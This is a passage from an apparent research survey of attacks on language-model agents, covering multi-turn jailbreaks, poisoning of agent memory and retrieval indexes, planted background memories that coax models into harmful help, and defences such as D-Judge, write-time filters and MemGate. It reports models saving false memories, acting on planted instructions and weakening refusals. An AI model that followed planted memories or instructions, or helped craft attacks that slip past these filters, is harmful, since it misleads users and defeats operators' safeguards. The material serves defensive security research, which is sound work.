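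Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages are sent, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score the experimenter will tolerate. If a five-message attack needs only its last two messages to stay within that limit, the horizon is 2 and its ratio to the full length is 0.4.

The ratio averaged 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B. It would have been 0.2 if the last message had always been enough, and 1 if every message had been necessary. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73, so the final message worked alone in just over half of them. TROJail, an attack that learns from experience, gave similar results against Llama-3.1-8B.

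Chance may have shortened some of these horizons. A model's replies vary from run to run, and the method tries several history lengths and keeps the shortest that works, so a lucky replay makes the earlier turns look less necessary than they were. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays for more robust estimates. They also stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The attacker may have needed the early turns to learn what to ask, even if the model did not need them to comply.

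A few recent exchanges may make the last request look like an ordinary continuation. This fits these results better than the simplest version of the accumulated-context explanation, in which a model's safety wears down as the conversation gets longer. If length were the main cause, removing half the messages should have undone more of the attacks. The effect of recent exchanges would also explain why the sharpest change in the circuit-breaker study usually came with the first earlier exchange. However, the studies used different models and attacks, and no single experiment has tested the whole explanation.

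### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated attackers rely on a judge model to measure their progress towards the objective. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MT-JailBench, presents a defence that makes this feedback unreliable. A small language model rewrites every reply before it leaves the system, keeping the meaning but choosing words that make a judge rate it as more harmful. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning. The inflated scores may lead the attacker to stop before the attack has succeeded, or to build on a message that achieved nothing.

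The researchers tested D-Judge on five multi-turn attacks, using the 159 HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the target. They calculated the success rate from the target's original replies because the rewritten ones would have misled the judge.

| Attack | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 6.3% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 2.5% |
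| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 5.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 8.6% |

The best of the conventional defences, a filter called Qwen3Guard, only reduced the average to 40.4%. Two detectors designed to track risk over a whole conversation left it at 50.2% and 54.2%, so analysing more of the conversation is not enough if the detector can't recognise the attack.

D-Judge works partly because some attackers stop as soon as their judge gives the top score. When the researchers let X-Teaming continue past that point, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still well below the 73.0% it reached with no defence. D-Judge's effect also depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. In a separate test of X-Teaming with a different scoring scale, D-Judge cut the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

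These results are also some of the best evidence that adaptation matters, because the defence doesn't change the target model, only what the attacker learns from it. An attacker who doesn't need that feedback could get around the defence. Gong and colleagues say that D-Judge is unlikely to stop messages already perfected on another model. A human attacker could probably also ignore the misleading tone, since the rewritten replies keep their meaning and a person can see whether they are useful.

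The drawback of D-Judge is that it also rewrites replies to ordinary users. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with the largest drops in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues point out that MT-Bench uses a language model to judge replies, so the rewriting may have distorted those scores as well. Accuracy hardly changed on a test of following precise instructions, which doesn't depend on such a judge.

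The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one), and a reply in an ordinary conversation needs 1.5 rewrites on average to pass the meaning check. A 400-token reply would therefore arrive about three seconds late. The wording may be a bigger drawback for honest users, because the system deliberately phrases its answers to look more harmful than they are.

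## Laboratory tests: poisoned agent memory across sessions

A multi-turn jailbreak normally loses its effect when the conversation ends. But if the agent keeps a memory, text from one session can influence later ones, including other people's sessions if several users share the store. For this to happen, the agent must first write the text to its memory, and many systems have a language model summarise or reword the text before storing it. Then, as with an ordinary poisoned index, the retriever must return the corrupted text and the model must use it.

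### Written, retrieved and used

With the extra stage, the probability that an attack succeeds becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose an employee's travel assistant reads a web page that falsely claims the company prefers a certain airline. In this invented example, the assistant saves the claim in 90% of trials. When the employee later asks about flights, the retriever returns the saved record half the time. When the assistant receives the record, it recommends the airline 60% of the time. The attack therefore succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of trials.

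Another assistant could have the same overall rate for quite different reasons:

| Invented example | Written | Retrieved once written | Used once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Assistant B | 30% | 90% | 100% | 27% |

The attack succeeds 27% of the time against both assistants, but for different reasons. If the attacker finds wording that the assistant always saves, success rises to 90% for assistant B but only to 30% for assistant A, where retrieval and use still limit it. Nearly all of B's protection comes from being selective about what it saves. A's operator should worry more about retrieval, since a retriever that always found the record would double A's rate to 54%.

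The stages also interfere with each other, because one piece of text has to get through all of them. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this with four published attacks on four open-source memory systems. When the planted text was reworded to match likely future queries, the systems stored 47.3% of it instead of 59.4%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, but 77.9% after the memory system had processed it. Multiplying 59.4% by 93.1% would suggest that 55% of the texts are both stored and retrieved, but the systems stored only 47.3% of the reworded texts.

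### Attackers who can write to the store

Early research skipped the writing stage by letting the attacker add records directly. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a trigger-based attack of this kind on three agents. They planted 20 records among the 23,000 past experiences in a driving agent's memory, four among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and two among the 700 past tasks of an agent for health records.

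Each planted record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as an abrupt stop for the driving agent. The researchers chose the trigger so that queries containing it lie close together in embedding space and far from everything else. The attacker needs an embedding model's parameters to compute the trigger, but triggers computed for one model often worked on others.

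The paper's summary gives an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, but the detailed results are weaker. Across agents running GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the average retrieval rate was 81.2%, and the harmful outcome, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of trials. The poisoned share was also higher than claimed for the health-record agent, where two records out of about 700 is nearly 0.3%. Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by less than 1% on average, so ordinary use would probably not reveal the attack.

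Even the 62.6% may include some failures that the attack did not cause. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, an older attack had an end-to-end success rate of 44.4%, although all the retrieved records were poisoned for only 2.8% of the questions. The same agent got 40.4% of its questions wrong with no attack. Some of the older attack's successes may have come from retrieving a mix of poisoned and genuine records, but ordinary mistakes could explain most of them.

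### Attackers who can only talk to the agent

Few attackers can write to an agent's memory directly. MINJA, a 2025 attack, needs only ordinary messages to the agent, which then creates the poisoned records itself. This makes the attack more realistic, but its requirements are strict. Zang and colleagues point out that the attacker's input has to end up in a store that the victim's sessions also read, such as a memory shared by several users. The attacker also has to prepare separate text for each question the victim might ask.

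In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) dispute another assumption, that agents store what they read more or less unchanged. They reran MINJA and AgentPoison on a plain store, which keeps text verbatim, and on three memory systems that use a language model to select and reword what they keep. A-Mem writes linked notes, LangMem fills in structured records, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. The researchers built a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine records, and by default planted one poisoned record in a single exchange. They adapted AgentPoison so that it also had to plant its record through conversation. The agents apparently ran GPT-4o-mini.

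| End-to-end success (personal, medical, financial agent) | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain store | 72%, 51%, 43% | 45%, 6%, 29% |
| A-Mem | 31%, 8%, 6% | 26%, 11%, 17% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 1% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 14% |

The near-zero results have different causes. LangMem stored MINJA's text in 98% of trials with the financial agent, but the retriever ranked it first for only 1% of the questions. Mem0 stored AgentPoison's text in 7% of trials with the medical agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the memory systems often dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or saved it separately from the harmful content.

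Rewording text stopped attacks that were not designed to survive it, but it does not make a memory system safe. The same researchers designed an attack to survive the rewording, and it succeeded in 77% to 95% of trials across the three systems and three agents. On the personal agent with Mem0, it succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The older attacks' low rates may also understate their risk, because the rates come from researchers presenting a rival method and a real attacker could try more than once. However, even on the plain store, MINJA cut the personal agent's accuracy on unrelated questions from 93% to 46%, so users would probably notice that something was wrong.

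### Documents that plant a memory

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), the attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user. He never talks to the assistant, can't see the user's memories, and takes no part in the later conversation.

The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as how the assistant should handle files. The researchers tested two common designs, one where the assistant decides what to save and one where a separate program watches the conversation and decides. For the later stages, they added false memories to a store of harmless ones and started new sessions without the document, half on related subjects and half on unrelated ones.

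The table gives the results for memories about actions. The last two columns cover related tasks only.

| Model | Written, assistant decides | Written, separate program decides | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
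| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |

On unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate was only 13% to 18%, and the models acted on a retrieved memory in 6% to 17% of cases. A false memory about exporting files is therefore a much more serious problem when the user wants to export a file than when they ask for a recipe. These retrieval rates come from a system in which a language model picks the relevant memories. Some assistants instead put every stored memory in the prompt, so the retrieval stage gives them no protection.

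The researchers also followed attacks through all three stages. The overall success rate ranged from 3% to 66% across the six models on related agent tasks, and was at most 5% on unrelated tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the lowest writing rate and often explicitly refused to save the false memory. But when the researchers put such a memory in its store anyway, the model acted on it in 60% of the related tasks where it was retrieved, which was still the lowest rate of the six but much closer to the others. The model may refuse to save a false memory but act on a stored one because it can see the suspicious document when it decides what to save, while in a later session the memory looks like something the user once said. The researchers think safety training may explain the refusals. If so, that training was much less effective at stopping the model from trusting false memories already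 in its store.

Results from one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and training is not the only factor that affects them. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers replaced its usual document format and memory tools with those of a Claude or Gemini assistant. Operators can therefore change the result by presenting documents differently, without changing the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also much less resistant to memories about preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them when it controlled its own memory.

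The researchers then tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the attack can work outside the laboratory, but they are not estimates of how often it works, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests. This selection explains how a model that saved 6.5% of one group of memories could save 96% here. The website tests also measured only whether the assistants saved the false memory, not whether it changed a later conversation.

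Instructions can sharply reduce the writing rate. The researchers used an automated method to improve a warning against saving memories from outside documents, and with it in place, no model saved more than 2.5% of the memories about actions. But when the attacker could adapt to the warning, Kimi K2.6's rate rose to 37.5%, while the other five models stayed at 7% or below.

### Effects over many sessions

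An agent may carry out dozens of tasks after reading a planted text, and the text can do harm in any of them. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result in the first session. In each later session the agent starts afresh, receives whatever its memory system retrieves, does an ordinary task and writes a record of the session to memory.

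The researchers compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They first used fixed attack texts, then had another model improve the texts over several rounds of practice runs. The next table shows the results for the improved texts when all the tasks were in one field, such as banking.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs with an affected task |
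|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never stored the text. Multiplying it by the next column therefore gives the share of later tasks affected, without a separate factor for how often the system stored the text.

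Graphiti stored the planted text every time but had the fewest affected tasks. It keeps full accounts of past sessions, but its search returns short facts extracted from them, and in one run that the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted instruction. Letta and A-Mem had a similar share of affected tasks, but Letta's were concentrated in fewer runs. Letta includes a core section of memory in every session, so planted text that gets into that section can keep affecting tasks for a long time. In longer sequences that mixed all four fields, the share of affected tasks fell over time for the other four systems but stayed at about 15% for Letta.

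Planted text can also spread within a memory. If the agent acts on a planted instruction, its record of that session may contain the instruction, which adds a new copy to the memory. With the improved texts on A-Mem, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original record would not have removed the attack in those cases.

All these agents began with empty memories, which is unusual outside a laboratory. In a further test, Yang and colleagues loaded each system with a history of ordinary conversations, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages, before the mixed sequences began. Letta still stored the planted text in 96% of runs, but its retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the text affected none of its later tasks. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core section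 and how it summarised new material.

Retrieval fell for the other systems too, by more than 30 percentage points for A-Mem and Memora. The planted text affected only 5.3% of Memora's later tasks, but 45% of its runs had at least one affected task. A low rate per task can add up over many tasks, which matters if the attacker needs only one wrong payment. The tests with a history used one model and 31 histories, so Letta's result of zero doesn't show that a full memory makes Letta immune.

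A long history didn't protect against the attack by Wang and colleagues, just as size alone gives little protection to an ordinary index. When they increased the number of genuine records from 1,000 to 7,000, the retriever still ranked the single planted record first for more than 95% of queries containing the trigger. Genuine memories can compete for retrieval with a planted general instruction about banking, but hardly any will resemble a query with an unusual trigger.

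### What a filter on new records catches

Checking each record before the agent saves it is an obvious defence. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that happens to share its name with the attack by Wang and colleagues. They used 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and smaller open models. With no defence, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 62.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 54.7%, and GPT-5 the highest, 66.9%, so the more capable model was no safer.

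A check on whether new records were consistent with existing ones cut the average to 20.1%, and a combination of defences cut it to 10.7%. Neither cost much, since accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94.4% to just under 94%. But the effect depended heavily on the kind of record. (The benchmark also includes content split across several records, a kind of attack that the next section covers.)

| Kind of planted record | No defence | Consistency check | Combined defences |
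|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Dormant until a certain task comes up | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

A dormant record might be a rule about who should receive a copy of the monthly accounts. It looks like an ordinary office routine when the agent saves it, so a filter is unlikely to reject it. Even with no defence in place, such records were more effective. That may be because a rule that names its task closely resembles later queries about the task, though the benchmark did not test this explanation.

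Gao and colleagues traced where attacks failed under write-time defences, averaging over models, memory designs and defences. The filters blocked openly harmful records in 40.2% of cases. In another 25.8%, the record got through and caused the harmful behaviour. In the remaining 34.0%, the record also got through, but the retriever didn't return it or it made no difference to the answer. An operator who looked only at the agent's behaviour would credit the filter with stopping 74% of these attacks, nearly twice its real share. If the operator later installed a better retriever, some of the stored records could start to do harm.

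Tool results and messages from other agents led to more harmful behaviour than messages from the user did. Memories that kept text in whole chunks were the most vulnerable, and those that broke it into separate facts were the least vulnerable. This difference between storage methods fits the reruns of AgentPoison and MINJA, in which rewording text before storage removed much of the attack.

### Memories that are true but misleading

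Filters for false or suspicious records are based on the assumption that an agent with accurate records will behave well. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by changing how an agent turns past experiences into a lasting rule. For instance, an agent might learn from real experiences that approving taxi fares without a receipt has always worked out well. It might then approve air fares without a receipt too, even though those experiences don't justify a rule that broad.

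The researchers compared a clean and a poisoned version of each case. They counted only questions that the agent answered as intended both with no memory and with the clean memory, so every successful attack broke behaviour that had worked before. The table shows multiple-choice results for three of the six models.

| What the attacker changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
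|---|---|---|---|
| The stored memory itself | 20.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Some of the experiences, by replacing them with invented ones | 19.1% | 48.7% | 78.5% |
| The situations that the genuine experiences cover | 46.9% | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Which genuine experiences the agent keeps | 52.4% | 68.3% | 84.3% |
| The order in which the agent processes genuine experiences | 37.1% | 74.5% | 95.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 mostly resisted corrupted memories and invented experiences, but a misleading selection of real experiences changed its behaviour in more than half of the cases. On the questions used for the selection test, it gave the intended answer 47.6% of the time with the misleading selection and 93.7% of the time when it could learn from the full set of experiences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 28.8% to 96.2%. The full set also contains more information, so this comparison isolates the effect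 of selection less cleanly than the main test, in which the clean and poisoned versions kept the same number of experiences.

The effect of order is stranger, because the agent processes exactly the same experiences either way. When the order was designed to mislead, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the intended answer to 42.1% of the questions, compared with 77.5% when the order was random. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 62.4% and 83.5%, respectively. Pan and colleagues found that the effect depends on which experiences come last and on how the memory is updated, so it may disappear in a system that updates memory differently.

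These rates measure how easily a model can be misled when researchers control the selection and order. An outside attacker would have to influence what the agent encounters and keeps, so the rates don't show how easy an attack would be. The table also doesn't rank the models by safety, because the eligible questions differ from model to model.

The best of the five existing defences tested reduced the average attack success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of the reduction came from the attacks on order, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. Against a misleading selection of genuine experiences, the success rate with the same defence was about 70%, slightly higher than with no defence. No single record in such a memory is false, so a defence would also have to consider which experiences are missing.

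## Laboratory tests: retrieval and several turns combined

In laboratory tests, earlier conversation has made planted documents less likely to produce false answers, while planted memories have made later harmful requests more likely to succeed. These results come from different kinds of attack. An outsider plants the documents and an innocent user holds the conversation, whereas the same person plants the memories and makes the harmful requests.

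### When the question comes at the end of a conversation

RAG Security Bench, the May 2025 benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks, includes a test with whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues had a language model break each target question from Natural Questions into a series of smaller questions, as a user might ask them. The system rewrote the query before each search. The attacker's texts were still those written for the original question, and the researchers scored only the answer to the final message. The table compares the results with those for single questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering in both cases.

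| Attack | Success, single question | Success, conversation | Corrupted texts in the top five, single question | Corrupted texts in the top five, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% | 44% | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 34% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 17% | 4.6 | 2.6 |

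All four attacks did worse in conversation, but none of them stopped working. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the query rewriting.

The small index from the section on formal analysis shows how this can happen. The first query was at (0.8, 0.6), and with k = 2 the retriever returned the corrupted passage C and the genuine passage A. Suppose the user has already asked several other questions, and the system rewrites the same message as a query at (0.28, 0.96).

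| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the original query | Cosine with the rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (genuine) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | about 0.94 |
| B (genuine) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| C (corrupted) | (0.9, 0.436) | about 0.98 | about 0.67 |

C falls from first place to third, so the model receives B and A but not the attacker's claim. C is still in the index, and nobody has noticed that it is false. A query closer to the original would retrieve it again.

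Rewriting could also move the query towards a corrupted passage. Suppose the clean index with A and B gains a corrupted passage D at (0.2, 0.98), and the system returns only one text. D's cosine with the original query is about 0.75, so it ranks below A. Its cosine with the rewritten query is above 0.99, so it ranks above both genuine passages. An attacker who could guess how conversations on a subject usually develop might write a passage to match the later query, and an attacker who is also the user wouldn't have to guess. The benchmark tested neither case. It measured only attacks that were prepared for a single question and then used in a conversation.

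PoisonedRAG still succeeded 62% of the time when the researchers paraphrased single questions, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain the drop. A query at the end of a conversation can differ from the original question more than a paraphrase does. It may include details from earlier messages, and the last of several smaller questions may not mean quite the same thing as the original.

Lost retrieval explains PoisonedRAG's results better than CorruptRAG-AK's. In the extreme case where the retriever always returned either all five corrupted texts or none, PoisonedRAG's texts would have reached the model for 96% of the single questions and 65% of the conversations. Dividing the attack's success rates by these figures gives 65% and 68%, so the model would have followed the texts about as often when it received them, but received them less often in conversations. For CorruptRAG-AK, the same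 calculation gives 93% and 75%, which suggests that the model was also less likely to follow the texts it received in conversations.

The planted instruction's success rate fell the most, to 17%, although it still filled about half of the average context. The instruction tells the model how to answer one specific question, so the model may have ignored it when the final question was slightly different. The benchmark didn't test this explanation, and an average count can't show how the corrupted texts were spread across the conversations.

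Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with six other models. PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 26% with GPT-4.1 to 46% with GPT-4.1-nano, and CorruptRAG-AK's from 32% with GPT-4.1 to 53% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Although the attacks succeeded least often with GPT-4.1, it answered correctly only 15% of the time under CorruptRAG-AK, so more than half of its answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted.

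The results for attacks that try to make a system refuse are harder to interpret. When a trigger-based attack adapted from AgentPoison was tested in conversation, the retriever returned none of the corrupted texts. The benchmark still recorded success rates of 30% with GPT-4o-mini and at least 70% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models must have refused for some other reason, and the judge counted the refusals as successes.

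The researchers had chosen questions that the clean system did not refuse, but it apparently did refuse some of them once they were turned into conversations. The trigger phrases may have contributed, since the researchers noticed that adding them often made a model say it didn't know. This problem affects the tests of false answers less, because a model is unlikely to give the attacker's particular wrong answer by accident.

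### What earlier turns may add

Conversation can also weaken a corrupted document after the retriever has returned it. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) placed three rounds of dialogue before each target question and left the question's wording unchanged. Language models wrote the dialogue, which went deeper into the question's subject with each round. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and each attack used one corrupted document per question. HijackRAG, an attack included for comparison, combines the question with an instruction to give the false answer.

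| Success without and with earlier dialogue | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | 90%, 61% | 74%, 54% | 74%, 57% |
| PoisonedRAG | 69%, 27% | 47%, 16% | 54%, 24% |
| HijackRAG | 57%, 48% | 39%, 28% | 40%, 29% |

The researchers describe no query rewriting in this test, so the retriever probably returned much the same texts with and without the dialogue. The drop would then come from how the model used those texts. The researchers suggest that the dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer, which competed with the false document.

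The differences between the attacks fit this explanation. PoisonedRAG's document mostly asserts the false answer, and it lost more than half of its success on every question set. AuthChain's document also offers a chain of reasons and a claimed authority, and it lost between 23% and 32% of its success. HijackRAG lost between 16% and 28%, perhaps because a model that follows an instruction isn't weighing evidence. This may also explain why a planted instruction kept most of its success here but collapsed in RAG Security Bench, where the final question had changed.

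This explanation is still untested. An unrelated dialogue of the same length would show whether any extra text has the same effect. A dialogue on the right subject with the correct answer removed would show how much the answer contributes. The dialogues also came from language models with considerable knowledge of the subjects. A real user may be confused or may repeat the false claim after finding it elsewhere, and such a conversation could support the corrupted document instead of competing with it.

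GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. With only one document, AuthChain still succeeded in more than half of the conversations. Conversation reduces the risk from this attack, but not enough to replace a defence.

### Planted background and harmful requests

In *Beyond Similarity* (June 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind RAG Security Bench, tested what happens when a user plants harmless-looking memories before making a harmful request. The attacker can change the agent's memory only by talking to it. He first mentions a role, hobby, project or other background, then later makes a harmful request that seems to fit it. The agent may treat the retrieved memory as evidence that he has a good reason for asking.

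Neither the memory nor the request needs to contain an instruction to ignore safety rules. Unlike MINJA, the attack also works on a memory that only the attacker uses.

The researchers tested three memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS) and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps persistent files and uses tools. They ran 750 cases from the PS-Bench test set and used Llama Guard to check whether the model gave help it should have refused.

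| Model | No memory | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.0% | 42.7% | 33.6% | 38.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 17.5% | 22.0% |

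Averaged over the six models, the success rate was 3.1% without memory and between 19.4% and 23.1% with it, depending on the memory system. One passage of the paper instead gives 3.9% and a range of 18.2% to 24.6%, which doesn't match these detailed results. The rate rose with memory in every row, and the choice of model affected it more than the choice of memory system.

Testing a model without memory was a poor guide to how safe it would be in an agent with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 refused every harmful request in the baseline, but with memory Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful help in about a fifth of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than either in the baseline but was the safest of the six models with memory.

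A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS wrote and retrieved the memories themselves, so the attack had to pass through all three stages of memory poisoning. For OpenClaw, the researchers skipped the writing stage by putting the memories directly into its files, so the results may overstate how often an attacker who can only talk to OpenClaw would succeed.

The comparison with no memory also combines several differences, since planted memories give the agent a relevant excuse, more text in its context and a general picture of the user. Adding unrelated memories of the same length would separate these effects. Irrelevant documents did not weaken refusals in the tests of retrieved web pages, so the relevance of the memories probably matters too, but this study didn't include that test.

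It is also unclear whether memory makes the excuse more convincing. A user can state a false job or project in the same message as the harmful request, and the study didn't compare this with retrieving the same background from memory. Its results therefore show that an excuse can work through memory, but not that it works better there. A memory system could make the excuse more credible by turning the user's claim into a short statement of fact, or less credible by dropping the details that linked it to the request.

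### Memories that are true

Zhang and colleagues describe PS-Bench as a test set for examining how ordinary, harmless memories that nobody planted can make a harmful request look legitimate. In their example, a user's stored conversations about wilderness survival could make a request about starting an uncontrolled fire look like part of the hobby.

The agent reads the same kind of record in either case. If a person really has the hobby, the memory is true and an accuracy check would correctly pass it, but the memory still doesn't justify every request on the subject. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to store a record from permission to let it influence a decision. Most memory systems grant both at once, because whatever the retriever ranks highly goes into the prompt.

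True memories can change actions as well as refusals. *Beyond Similarity* tested another 105 cases in which the agent had to choose settings for a tool, such as whether to validate a change, keep a log or ask for approval. The stored memories described everyday traits, such as impatience or a wish to keep things quick. Averaged over the six models, the agents chose inappropriate settings in 39% of cases without memory and in 61% to 76% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 22.9% to as high as 91.4%.

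The baseline is high because the task is difficult even without memory, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The paper's introduction gives a baseline of 5.1%, which contradicts its own table. The effect has the same direction for all six models and all four systems, so the overall result is more credible than any single figure. It also means that for someone who wants an agent to skip an approval step, planting a note about the user's temperament, true or false, might have much of the same effect as planting an instruction to skip approvals.

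### Why conversation helps in one case and harms in the other

In the tests of false answers, the user wants the truth and has no connection with the attacker. The user's messages are likely to be unrelated to the planted document or to contradict it. They can move the search away from the document and give the model evidence for the right answer. The attacker wrote the document before the conversation began and can't adjust it.

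In the tests of harmful requests, the user is an attacker who wants help that the model should refuse. The attacker writes both the background and the request to match, which also makes the memory easy to retrieve. The history is unlikely to contain anything that counts against the request, because the attacker would have no reason to include it.

The two goals also differ in what the model has to get right. A factual question usually has a correct answer, which the model may have learned in training or may find in another text. Whether the model refuses a request often depends on its information about the person asking, which may come only from that person.

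If this explanation is right, conversation should make a poisoned document more effective when the attacker can influence what the user says or what the agent remembers about earlier turns. A planted excuse should become less effective when query rewriting moves the search away from it or when the store also contains memories that contradict it. Researchers could test both predictions. If they hold, the effect of conversation depends on these conditions, and a general claim that longer conversations make agents safer or less safe would be misleading.

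### Deciding which memories to use

*Beyond Similarity* also presents a defence, called MemGate, which acts when the agent retrieves a memory instead of when the agent saves it. An ordinary retriever first picks a small set of candidate memories. A small neural network then compares each candidate $m$ with the query $q$ and produces a mask $g$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the memory's embedding by the mask, entry by entry, and ranks the candidates again:

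$$S(q, m) = \cos\big(q,\; m \odot g(q, m)\big)$$

In an example with two entries, the query is again at (0.8, 0.6) and a misleading memory lies at (0.9, 0.436), with a cosine of about 0.98. If the network gives the misleading memory the mask (0.2, 1), its embedding becomes (0.18, 0.436) and its cosine falls to about 0.86. A useful memory at (0.6, 0.8) with a mask of (1, 1) keeps its cosine of 0.96 and now ranks first. An agent that uses only one memory would then leave out the misleading one, but an agent that uses two could still include it. MemGate therefore works best when the store holds enough better memories to fill all the places available.

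The researchers trained the network on 1,640 pairs of memories, each with one that suits a query and one that doesn't. GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs from general descriptions of the risks, without using the test cases. The training rewarded the network for ranking the suitable memory higher and penalised heavy masking of suitable memories, so that the network wouldn't suppress everything.

With GPT-4o-mini, planted memories succeeded 16.8% to 29.7% of the time. MemGate cut this to between 3.7% and 4.4%, close to the 2.5% rate without memory. With MemGate, OpenClaw's score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose slightly from 38.9 to 40.8. The median time for a memory search rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

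MemGate had much less effect on an agent's tendency to agree with the user's stored beliefs. For GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw, it lowered the failure rate only from 33.5% to 31.5%, while the rate without memory was 25.0%. The researchers think that some of this tendency comes from the model itself, which a filter on memories can't change.

These tests used existing cases, and none of the memories was written to get past the gate. An attacker who knew how MemGate works could look for background that the network accepts, much as attackers have learned to write text that survives rewording by a memory system. The network also receives only the current query and one memory at a time, so it may miss cases where several acceptable memories together support a harmful request.

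### Checking one record or the whole history

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compares eight kinds of defence in 3,249 sessions with three model families. In its tests, an attack succeeds if the model adopts a false premise inserted into the stored conversation, a retrieved text or the current message.

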